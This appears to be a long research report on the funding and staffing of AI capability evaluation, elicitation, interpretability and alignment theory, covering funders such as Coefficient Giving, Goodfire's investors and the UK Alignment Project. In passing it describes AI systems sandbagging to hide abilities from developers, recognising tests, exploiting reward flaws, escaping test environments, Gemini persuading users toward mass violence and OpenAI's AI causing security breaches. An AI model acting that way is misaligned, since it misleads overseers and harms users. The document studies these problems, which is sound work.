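The answer would help testers decide when to stop. Suppose a team raises a model's score to 40 per cent after one week of elicitation, 55 per cent after two, 60 per cent after four and 61 per cent after eight. The last four weeks added only one point, so the team is probably close to the highest score its methods can reach. If it had stopped after the first week, it would have missed a third of the final score. A different method might still raise the score, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit.

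Open Philanthropy also asked, "Can supervised fine-tuning reliably mitigate under-elicitation and sandbagging?", a question it took from the British institute's list of priorities for academic research. It also asked how to measure the human effort that goes into prompts and scaffolds. If testers recorded those hours, outsiders could calculate the cost of elicitation instead of guessing what share of staff time it takes up. The funder was also interested in bounties for anyone who could beat the evaluation scores that companies report. Each bounty paid would reveal a case of under-elicitation.

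A week before the deadline, one of the funder's staff appealed for more applications in *Evals projects I'd like to see*. The funder had received many strong proposals for benchmarks, but plenty of easy work remained on access and the science of evaluation. The staff member compared current testing to "model whispering" and described a significant "elicitation gap" between what leading AI companies and outside testers could get from the same model. One suggestion was to hide a known ability behind a password and compare ways of recovering it, as in *The Elicitation Game*.

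A reader replied that systematic research on improving models after training might speed up AI progress. The reader proposed measuring how much each later technique would have improved an old model. The staff member saw value in this, but thought tests on the newest models would reveal more about the upper limit, and doubted that outsiders would accelerate the field much.

The appeal suggests that a lack of money wasn't the only reason for the shortage of elicitation research. The funder had asked for it, but researchers mostly offered benchmarks. A benchmark gives an academic a named product that other people will use and cite for years. An improved scaffold may be obsolete when the next model comes out, and the companies may already have a better one they haven't published.

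### Adding up the elicitation grants

Coefficient Giving has since closed the second call. Its notice in *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* does not include a total for the resulting grants, although Coefficient gave one for the first call.

One small grant from the same period was partly for something like elicitation. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, Epoch planned a tournament to find out how well human mathematicians do on the problems. It also planned tests to help ensure that its benchmarks "fully capture model capabilities", which is the elicitation part of the grant.

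The grants with a stated elicitation purpose therefore total less than $70,000, or under 0.3 per cent of what the 2023 call awarded. Actual spending on elicitation must be much higher, because organisations also use Coefficient's general support grants for it.

### Epoch AI and the $22.7 million entry

Epoch AI is the clearest example of such general support. Its *Funders* lists nine contributions from Coefficient since June 2022, totalling $47.8 million. Almost half of that is one entry for $22,732,096, dated October 2026.

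October 2026 is probably the date of the award rather than of a payment for one year. The entry is more than two and a half times the size of any earlier one. Epoch also lists general support of $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million in April 2025. These amounts differ so much that they look like separate awards rather than instalments of one. However, Epoch does not say what the dates refer to or how long the new grant lasts.

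How the new grant compares with earlier funding on an annual basis depends heavily on its length. The three April grants covered about three and a half years at an average of $5.6 million a year. If the new grant covers three years, Epoch will receive $7.6 million a year, about a third more than before. If the grant covers two years, the annual amount will be $11.4 million, about twice as much as before.

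Epoch also does not publish the share that goes to evaluation. Its other work includes research on data centres, computing trends and the cost of developing AI, and Coefficient gave it a separate $2.74 million in March 2026 to track data centres. If a quarter to a half of the new grant goes to evaluation, that would be $5.7–11.4 million in total, or $1.9–3.8 million a year over three years.

Elicitation is probably a small part of Epoch's evaluation work, because Epoch likely compares models using a standard setup, as ARC Prize does. If it makes up a tenth to a fifth of that work, the grant will provide $0.2–0.8 million a year for elicitation.

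Epoch also earns fees from clients. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors don't subsidise the clients. In 2025 it built a software engineering benchmark for one client, METR, so the two organisations' budgets overlap slightly.

### FAR.AI's $30 million

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, studies how AI systems fail under attack, among other safety problems. In January 2026 it announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during the previous year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

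The $30 million is the total promised to FAR.AI in 2025, not its income for that year. The announcement doesn't divide the total by funder, year or subject. FAR.AI planned to double its research team from 15 to more than 30 people, start a technical governance division, support at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. If the commitments last three years and two-thirds of the money goes to research, the research budget is about $6.7 million a year. Evaluation might take a fifth to two-fifths of that, or $1.3–2.7 million, since FAR.AI also works on making models more robust and on formal safety arguments.

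One of FAR.AI's tests shows why persistence matters in evaluation. The team found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. A tester who tried only the direct request would have reported that the model was safe. The test measured Gemini's willingness to persuade more than its skill at persuasion. Google later built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

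### Other funders

Other programmes are smaller or less specific to evaluation. The table combines figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Epoch and Founders Pledge. Each average is the total divided by the number of grants.

| Programme | Total | Average grant | Closest example to elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
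| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | $63.1 million | $549,000 | General support for Epoch AI ($451,000) |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety grants in 2025 | $10 million | $370,000 | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems at Epoch AI (amount unpublished) |
| AI Safety Fund, latest group of grants | Over $5 million | About $460,000 | FAR.AI's study of the "safety-adversary gap" |
| Founders Pledge, first half of 2026 | $1.2 million | $233,000 | FAR.AI's manipulation tests ($500,000) |

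The **Survival and Flourishing Fund** was set up to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, one of METR's donors. Part-time reviewers recommend the grants. In 2026 the fund was offering a prize of $5–20 million for setting up inspections in which AI companies check one another for security risks, such as models escaping from test environments. Those inspections would need people who understand testing, but wouldn't measure the most a model can do.

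**Schmidt Sciences**, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academics. It closed three calls for proposals on AI safety in 2026, covering trustworthy AI, interpretability and systems with several AI agents. By 1 November it had not announced recipients for any. For the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences and partners including Google DeepMind offered up to $10 million in total, in grants of up to $1 million each.

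The **AI Safety Fund** is the grant programme that best fits evaluation research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI established it in 2023 with several philanthropists, and it has had just over $10 million to spend. Its latest 11 grants came from more than 100 proposals. Six of the projects appear from their titles to be evaluations, including a SecureBio project on whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. A seventh, by Faculty, is automated red-teaming for biosecurity. If the grants were equal in size, those seven received about $3 million.

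FAR.AI's project is probably the closest in that group to funded elicitation research. Judging by its title, it appears to compare how dangerous a model is with its safeguards working and after an adversary gets round them. But the Frontier Model Forum, which now manages the fund, plans to use what remains for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new recipients in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

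Founders Pledge put $763,000 of its $1.2 million into evaluation. Besides funding FAR.AI, it gave $200,000 to Apart Research for six months of manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of test results. The American government's testing centre has adopted the common format that the coalition developed for recording results.

Several newer programmes could pay for elicitation:

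- Coefficient started Project Tailwind in September 2026 to fund new AI safety organisations. It offers from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for expansion.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety. It had not published a list of them by November.
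- Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research. Its interests include red-teaming methods and models' awareness of being tested, and grants can cover computing costs and the time of experts on its platform.
- The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund for individuals and young organisations. That is between €7 million and €17 million a year, depending on how quickly he spends it.

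### How much depends on one funder

Coefficient provided about three-quarters of evaluators' philanthropic funding that can be assigned to a funder. The table counts the full value of each grant from 2022 to 2026, including general support. It excludes government programmes such as the British institute's Challenge Fund.

| Grants | Coefficient Giving | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark call | $25.0 million | – |
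| Epoch AI | $47.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Apollo Research | $3.7 million | – |
| METR (Audacious Project and Survival and Flourishing Fund) | – | $17.5 million |
| AI Safety Fund, evaluation and red-teaming | – | $3.0 million |
| Founders Pledge, evaluation | – | $0.8 million |
| Total | $76.5 million | $23.5 million |

Coefficient's share depends on two large sums that the recipients haven't divided by donor. The share would rise to 82 per cent if Coefficient had promised all of FAR.AI's $30 million, and fall to 59 per cent if it had promised none. Including METR's $71 million in recent commitments could lower it to about 38 per cent, if none of either sum came from Coefficient. Dependence on Coefficient is therefore strongest among benchmark builders and at Epoch, where it has given 96 per cent of the donations listed with an amount. METR has a broader group of donors.

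AI safety as a whole has been similarly dependent on one funder. Manifund's estimates for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72 per cent. For 2026, Coefficient is expected to give $1 billion of a total $1.85 billion, or 54 per cent, although the total counts some money twice and Coefficient's figure also covers other catastrophic risks. These forecasts can change quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s forecast for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy fell from $350 million in an earlier edition to $200 million in the November edition.

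### Objections and the funders' answers

Coefficient could change its priorities and stop funding Epoch. If its new grant is worth $7.6 million a year, replacing it would take about 13 times the roughly $0.6 million a year that Epoch's other listed donors have given since 2023. FAR.AI argues that having several funders helps it survive changes in the funding climate, keep its research independent and offer researchers long-term jobs. But smaller funders have not been more dependable. The AI Safety Fund is running out of money, and the Navigation Fund seems never to have given the $20 million a year it once announced for AI safety.

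A dominant funder's choices can also leave some research topics without major funding. When Open Philanthropy excluded work on better agent designs from its $25 million call, no other programme of similar size funded it. Open Philanthropy showed that it can correct such a gap by including elicitation in its next call, but researchers had to wait more than a year.

One response is to recruit other donors. Open Philanthropy said that more than 20 other philanthropists wanted to hear about the AI grants it recommended, though each gave far less than it did. This spreads the cost, but one organisation still picks the projects. In 2026, by contrast, different reviewers assessed applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, but Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, provided $29 million, or 46 per cent of the money.

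The funders also have personal and professional ties to each other and to other organisations in the field. Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 call, was married to Paul Christiano, the founder of METR's former parent organisation, and the call recommended METR's testing resources to applicants. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship in a footnote. Cotra also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. FAR.AI, which receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is one of the organisations the fund's managers consult about controversial grants, although they say those consulted cannot approve or veto them. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. Disclosure lets outsiders take them into account, but it doesn't give applicants with unpopular ideas other funders to approach.

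Some critics worry instead that paying for better tests helps companies build more powerful AI. Princeton's Narasimhan had helped develop ReAct, an influential agent design that Open Philanthropy cited in its 2023 call as an example of work it would not fund. His grant was for a benchmark, but developers can use a good benchmark to improve their agents. Open Philanthropy considered this argument before launching the call and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. In 2025 it asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers.

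Funders may also have financial interests in AI. Coefficient has begun investing in AI and biosecurity companies. To keep its AI policy funding independent of companies the policy would affect, it announced in October 2026 that it would by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same, because its wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. Its grants would make evaluators less dependent on Coefficient, but evaluators that accepted them would be relying on a funder whose wealth falls if OpenAI does badly.

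## Interpretability and other alignment research: funders and employers

Many interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, work at the same AI companies as the evaluators. Others work at start-ups, non-profits and universities. Investors have put more than $200 million into one of the start-ups. Alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual study of how to make AI systems act as intended, receives almost no money from investors and depends mostly on grants.

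### What interpretability research requires

Capability testers can often work with only a model's answers, but interpretability researchers also need its activations, the internal numbers that lead to each answer. Recording activations requires access to the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, so researchers have to work with the company that owns the model or use a model whose weights anyone can download.

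Sparse coding is one of the most popular methods. Researchers run a large amount of text through a model and save the activations from one of its layers. They then train a second network to rebuild each set of activations from a handful of "features", chosen from a list of thousands or millions. If one feature is active mainly on text about deception, researchers can watch for it, or strengthen it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

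Activation data quickly becomes hard to handle. If a layer produces 8,192 two-byte numbers for each token, a billion tokens produce about 16 terabytes. Interpretability teams therefore need engineers as well as scientists, much as evaluation teams do.

The *Shallow Review* lists 44 papers on sparse coding for 2025, more than for any other interpretability method. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team got negative results when it tried the method on practical tasks, and made it a lower priority. The team now favours "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simpler tools to specific safety problems. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's activations for signs of behaviour such as lying. A 2025 estimate of the number of people working on sparse coding could therefore be out of date, even if all of them still work on interpretability.

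### Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Author lists give a rough idea of the size of company teams. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* lists 35 authors for an Anthropic-led paper on finding a model's hidden objectives. They include Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, and the heads of several other safety teams. If a third to a half of the authors were interpretability staff, 12 to 18 interpretability staff worked on the paper.

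The whole team is probably larger. Anthropic has advertised for a manager to support some of the team's researchers and engineers, which suggests it has several groups. A reasonable estimate is 20 to 50 people. The estimate would be higher if it included Anthropic's separate "model psychiatry" team, whose head, Jack Lindsey, also publishes interpretability research.

Google DeepMind's paper setting out its pragmatic approach has eight authors. Dividing the company's safety staff equally among its seven safety teams gave 8 to 16 people per team, so the two methods give roughly similar estimates.

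OpenAI is the hardest to estimate. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists interpretability as one of six existing groups within the company's Safety Systems organisation. The table uses an assumed headcount of 5 to 15 people and a staff cost of $0.8 million per person, the central figure used earlier for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. It excludes computing costs.

| Company | Interpretability staff | Method | Annual staff cost |
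|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20–50 | Authors of one paper, scaled up | $16–40 million |
| Google DeepMind | 8–16 | Authors of one paper and equal division of safety staff | $6–13 million |
| OpenAI | 5–15 | Assumed size of one group | $4–12 million |

OpenAI seems to have wanted more interpretability expertise than it had. In the summer of 2026, while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with the interpretability company Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire (The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). But OpenAI may have had other reasons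 to consider buying Goodfire, such as getting its software or keeping it away from a rival.

### Goodfire and its investors

Goodfire began in June 2024 and had about 39 employees in early 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. By then it had raised $207 million in three rounds.

| Date | Amount | Investors include |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | – |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures (lead), Lightspeed, Anthropic |
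| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital (lead), Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

The February round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion and was nearly four times the $40 million that Vals AI raised for its benchmarks six months later. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic as an investor in the second round. If Anthropic has kept its shares, it owns part of a company that is now helping its main rival, OpenAI, monitor training runs.

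Investors are paying for more than research. In Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company divides its business into three kinds of work:

- **Designing models.** Goodfire sells access to a platform on which customers can inspect a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. It reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by using interpretability during training.
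- **Scientific discovery.** The company looks inside specialised models for knowledge that scientists don't yet have. It identified a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease in a model built by the company Prima Mente, and it also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute.
- **Basic research.** Goodfire continues to study how neural networks work, without a particular customer in mind.

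At IFP's $454,000 per person, Goodfire's 39 employees cost about $18 million a year. The $150 million would pay them for more than eight years, so the investors must expect the company to grow or to spend heavily on computing. If Goodfire spends the money over three years, its budget will be $50 million a year, plus whatever it earns from customers.

Goodfire might spend a third to a half of that on basic research, which is a generous guess and would come to $17–25 million a year. The same share of its staff in early 2026 was 13 to 20 people, who would have cost $6–9 million. The lower range is a better estimate of research spending at the time of the announcement, and the higher range is what the money could fund once Goodfire has hired more people.

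Some of the product work arguably counts too. A tool that lets a hospital find out why its model made a mistake could also help a safety researcher, and customers' fees help pay for engineers and equipment that the research needs. Goodfire has published work on collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, which few universities could afford to do. It has also studied how to monitor whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which is a problem for evaluators too. But the company has to earn a return for its investors, and work on Alzheimer's disease does little to make advanced AI safer. Counting all $207 million as alignment funding would greatly overstate the research budget.

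### Non-profits, universities and donors

Outside the companies, the mix of funders varies with the type of research. The table shows six of the interpretability entries in the *Shallow Review*, with the reviewers' estimates of full-time equivalents (FTE).

| Research area | FTE | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| Finding concepts in activations and monitoring them | 50–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
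| Tracing behaviour back to training data | 30–60 | Academic groups |
| Detecting lies and deception | 10–50 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Studying how structures form during training | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Studying the geometry of a model's representations | 10–50 | Academic groups, Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving |
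| Checking whether a model implements a known algorithm | 10–30 | Academic groups, Google DeepMind, Goodfire |

Companies support the research closest to producing a working monitor. Donors and universities pay for more of the basic science, which researchers can often do on small models. For example, the research organisation Timaeus studies how structures form during training, and Simplex studies the geometry of representations.

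Adding up such entries would count some people twice. The reviewers name the same ten people under "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", and give 30 to 60 FTE for each. The ten include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom could be a full-time interpretability researcher.

Lie detection research also overlaps with capability evaluation. For example, AI Security Institute researchers have trained models to underperform and then looked for signs of sandbagging in the models' activations.

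Grant totals for interpretability alone are scarce. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Even if all of it had gone to interpretability, that would be less than a tenth of Goodfire's 2026 funding round. The $12 million figure probably counts only grants for specific projects, since Manifund estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

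### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million for outside researchers. New backers added £12 million by February 2026, bringing the total to just over £27 million (about $36 million). OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

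The other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the donor Schmidt Sciences. Two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also contribute. Only OpenAI's contribution is public, so it's impossible to work out how much of the £27 million comes from taxpayers.

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects in eight countries, about one in 13 applications.

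UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the grant range as £50,000 to £1 million. The average is £450,000, or less if the £27 million includes the value of donated computing. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more. Recipients can also get cloud computing, free use of AI models, advice from the institute's researchers and, in some cases, venture capital to commercialise their work.

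UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sets out 11 research areas, roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most practical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
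10. Methods for post-training and elicitation
11. AI control

The institute chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated, which helps to explain why so many of them are theoretical. One grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study rules and incentives. Among other things, they will examine how deciding what an AI system remembers and forgets could shape its behaviour. Another grant went to Stanford researchers testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns.

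A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. The institute says the reviewers and the moderation board chose the projects, so his advisory role doesn't show that he influenced the decision.

Two of the projects belong to researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. Amii (2026) reports that the projects' funding comes through a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so the safety institute's budget overlaps with the £27 million.

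In February the government promised a second round for that summer. The institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. The £27 million is therefore a one-off sum rather than an annual budget. If most grants last two years, it comes to £13.5 million a year.

### How much of the Alignment Project reaches evaluation

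Some of the money pays for evaluation, but mostly to test whether models behave as intended. Three of the 11 areas have evaluation or elicitation in their names.

UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* uses "elicitation" to cover ways of refining a model's behaviour, such as training it to give consistent answers without human labels, or making it harder for a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewards it. A researcher could do all of this without finding out the most a model can do, which is what "elicitation" means in work on dangerous capabilities.

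The benchmark area is also mainly about alignment. According to UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, it includes scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people lack the expertise, time or money to check. It also covers testing against models that may try to deceive their supervisors.

The reinforcement learning area is closest to capability evaluation because it covers sandbagging. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that hides an ability during training so that its developers won't change it. A method for catching such a model would make an inability argument more convincing.

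At least one grant addresses this problem by funding five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to study for two years whether models know when they are being tested. They plan to publish benchmarks, ways of detecting test awareness from a model's internal activity, and techniques for reducing it. Their work also covers models that deliberately underperform. If the grant was no larger than £1 million, the usual maximum, it provides at most £100,000 per researcher per year.

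If the project divided its money equally among the 11 areas, the three areas would receive £7.4 million. If a tenth to a quarter of that helps measure capability, that comes to £0.7–1.8 million in total, or about £0.4–0.9 million a year over two years. The total for evaluation of all kinds could be several times higher. But even £0.9 million a year for capability is far less than the £26–40 million a year that the AI Security Institute probably spends on capability evaluation itself.

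### Who pays for alignment theory

Alignment theorists try to find out what would have to be true for an AI system to be safe, often with mathematical models or proofs. For example, some study debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They ask when an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even if its opponent lies. If they prove that it always wins under certain conditions, the result applies to every debate that meets those conditions, including ones nobody has tried.

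Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, argues that such guarantees suit problems in which a powerful system may search for a way around any safeguard. A test can't cover everything such a system might try. But a proof's assumptions may not hold for real models. For example, a theorem about a perfectly rational debater may be of little help with a chatbot that makes mistakes and was trained on millions of bad arguments.

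The field has several small research programmes, most of them funded by grants. The *Shallow Review* estimates that 10 to 100 FTE work on "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a system's output comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Its funders include ARIA, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Canadian research bodies. ARIA, the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and others fund LawZero's programme, which has one to ten FTE. The Astera Institute supports a programme of one to five FTE that studies how human social instincts might be reproduced in AI.

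The listed funders of these three programmes include no venture capital firms or AI companies. However, AI companies pay for some theory indirectly through the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind funds related research on flaws in reward-based training.

The Alignment Project may be one of the largest sources of money for theory. Its first five research areas are mainly mathematical. If the project divided its money equally among all its areas, these five would get about £12 million, or £6 million a year over two years. At £100,000 to £150,000 per researcher a year, that would support roughly 40 to 60 people. But many recipients already have university jobs. For example, the Stanford professors Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are among the researchers whose projects won grants, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Such grants probably redirect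 established academics and pay for some students and assistants, so they are likely to create fewer than 40 to 60 new jobs.

Relying on grants makes theorists' jobs less secure. A two-year grant awarded in February 2026 will run out in early 2028, and a theorist has no product to sell if there isn't another funding round. But a theorist with a permanent university post can keep working on a problem after the grant ends, while an evaluator who loses access to a company's unreleased models may have to stop.

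### How funding and costs differ from evaluation

Governments employ many capability testers directly, partly because companies are more willing to share unreleased models and sensitive results with a government than with a university. Governments mostly support interpretability and theory through grants to outside researchers, who can publish their work and don't need security clearance. The AI Security Institute is an exception because it employs its own alignment and control researchers.

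Company money also causes fewer problems in alignment research than in capability evaluation. If OpenAI pays for a theorem about debate, the result doesn't evaluate one of its products, and other mathematicians can check the proof. Outsiders often can't check a capability test in the same way. OpenAI could still influence which questions alignment researchers study.

Evaluators need access to the newest models, but interpretability researchers can learn a lot from older, openly available ones if newer models work similarly. Theorists often don't need a model until they want to test a result.

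These needs affect how each group spends its money. The table compares three hypothetical teams of five, assuming a full staff cost of $300,000 per person.

| Team | Staff cost | Computing | Computing as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | $1.5 million | $20,000 for small experiments | 1% |
| Interpretability on open models | $1.5 million | $280,000 for 16 rented processors running all year at $2 an hour each | 16% |
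| Capability evaluation | $1.5 million | $1 million for 50 large test runs at $20,000 each | 40% |

An interpretability team at an AI company might spend far more than this on computing if it studies the company's largest model, and an evaluation team that runs short question-and-answer tests might spend far less. Free model access would remove most of the evaluators' computing bill. Without it, a donor with $1 million could pay for about three theorists or two evaluators for a year.

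## Headcount and money side by side

Two surveys from 2025 estimate how many people work on technical AI safety and what kind of research they do. Neither has a category for elicitation. One counts at least three times as many interpretability researchers as the other, mostly because their methods differ.

### Two ways to count the field

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, compiled by Arb Research with funding from Coefficient Giving, starts from published work. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links, kept about 800 and sorted them into research agendas. For most agendas they also estimated staff in full-time equivalents, usually as a wide range such as 10 to 50. They spent only about two hours on each entry, and they describe how they gathered papers in more detail than how they estimated staff.

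Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) starts from employers instead and lists about 70 organisations with 629 full-time equivalents. Three of them, with 25 people between them, had closed, which leaves 604. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. Some of the guesses look low. For example, he gave Google DeepMind 30 people, but a reader put its safety team at more than 40.

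McAleese assigned each organisation to one category, so his evaluation total leaves out evaluation staff at organisations he categorised differently. He counted all 40 Anthropic staff as interpretability researchers, including the company's Frontier Red Team, and put Google DeepMind's 30 under "misc". His evaluation total covers only the British institute (50 people), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). He listed the American testing centre (10) and the EU AI Office (50) separately, as non-technical organisations.

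The table compares the two surveys, using sums of their individual entries.

| Research area | *Shallow Review* (FTE) | McAleese (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 384–934 | 122 |
| Evaluation and red-teaming of all kinds | At least 361 | 100 |
| Capability evaluation only | At least 150 | – |
| Alignment theory | 14–73, without agent foundations | 12 |
| Elicitation | – | – |

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also counts more than 500 people working on adjusting models' outputs. Adding those in interpretability and evaluation brings the total to at least 1,245, over twice McAleese's total for the whole field.

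One reader suspected that McAleese was missing a lot of people. McAleese had raised his figures for earlier years since his 2022 survey, and the reader inferred that the real total might also be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the new one. That would put the field at roughly 900 to 1,200 people and close much of the gap. But McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a simpler model, which gives each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since its founding. This raises the earlier figures even if he had missed nobody.

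Neither survey seems to have a 2026 edition yet. McAleese estimated that technical staff were growing by 21 per cent a year, and the reviewers put the field's growth at around 20 per cent. At that rate, his 604 people would be about 730 in late 2026. Actual growth is probably faster, because his model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers as early as 2010, and inflated early figures make growth look slower. As a rough check on the companies alone, Olson (2026) suggests in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most.

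### What the sums include

The interpretability total in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* comes from 14 entries. The largest, with 100 to 200 people, is reverse engineering, which tries to work out the steps of a model's internal computation. Some researchers are named under both "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, and counting them only once lowers the total to 354 to 874 people.

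Other overlaps are harder to remove. For example, a researcher who uses sparse coding to reverse-engineer a model fits under both headings. If the average researcher appears in two entries, the total falls to 192–467, still well above McAleese's 122. But he undercounts, since he lists only two university groups under interpretability.

Two of the 12 evaluation entries, capability evaluations and red-teaming, are listed as "100+", so the sum is at least 361, with no upper limit. If both were 100 to 200, like the entry for reverse engineering, the range would be 361 to 890, almost the same as the range for interpretability.

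The evaluation entries overlap too. METR, for example, appears under capability evaluations, autonomy and general-ability metrics. If the two largest entries already include everyone in the other ten, the minimum headcount drops from 361 to 200.

For the middle count, six of the entries are relevant:

| Entry | FTE |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 100+ |
| Autonomy | 10–50 |
| Biological, chemical and other weapons | 10–50 |
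| Sandbagging | 10–50 |
| Metrics of general ability | 10–50 |
| Self-replication | 10–20 |
| Total | At least 150 |

Here too, the minimum would be only 100 if the first entry included the specialists in the other five. If the entries don't overlap and "100+" means up to 200, the maximum is 420.

The review excludes general capability tests and most work on misuse. This has the opposite effect, because the evaluation totals leave out some people who measure what models can do. Epoch AI has 25 people across McAleese's two lists, and the benchmark company Vals AI has about 30. Adding both would raise the lower bound from 150 to about 205, though few of those 55 people study dangerous abilities. The exclusion hardly affects interpretability or theory, so it makes evaluation look smaller by comparison.

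Theory is small in both surveys. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has no estimate for agent foundations, the study of basic concepts such as what it means for a system to have goals. McAleese counts eight people in that area at organisations that are still active, and adding them gives a total of 22 to 81 people. A broader definition would add the 12 to 115 people in the three programmes that try to build AI systems to be safe from the start. Almost all of them work on "guaranteed safe" AI, so the upper end of that broader estimate depends heavily on one vague entry.

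### The organisations in one table

Adding up organisations one at a time avoids some of these problems. The next table brings together the estimates from earlier sections and marks how much confidence each deserves:

- A means that the organisation or a government published the figure.
- B means that it follows from published figures with modest assumptions, or comes from an outside estimate.
- C means that it rests on a guess about the size of a team or how staff divide their time.

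The narrow count assumes that evaluators spend between a fifth and a half of their time on elicitation. For Epoch AI and FAR.AI, which mostly compare models in standard setups or study other safety problems, it assumes a tenth to a fifth.

| Organisation | Annual money | Year | Wide count | Middle count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million (A) | 2025–26 | 250 (A) | 40–60 (C) | 8–30 (C) |
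| US testing centre | $10–15 million (B) | 2026 | About 30 (B) | About 20 (C) | 4–10 (C) |
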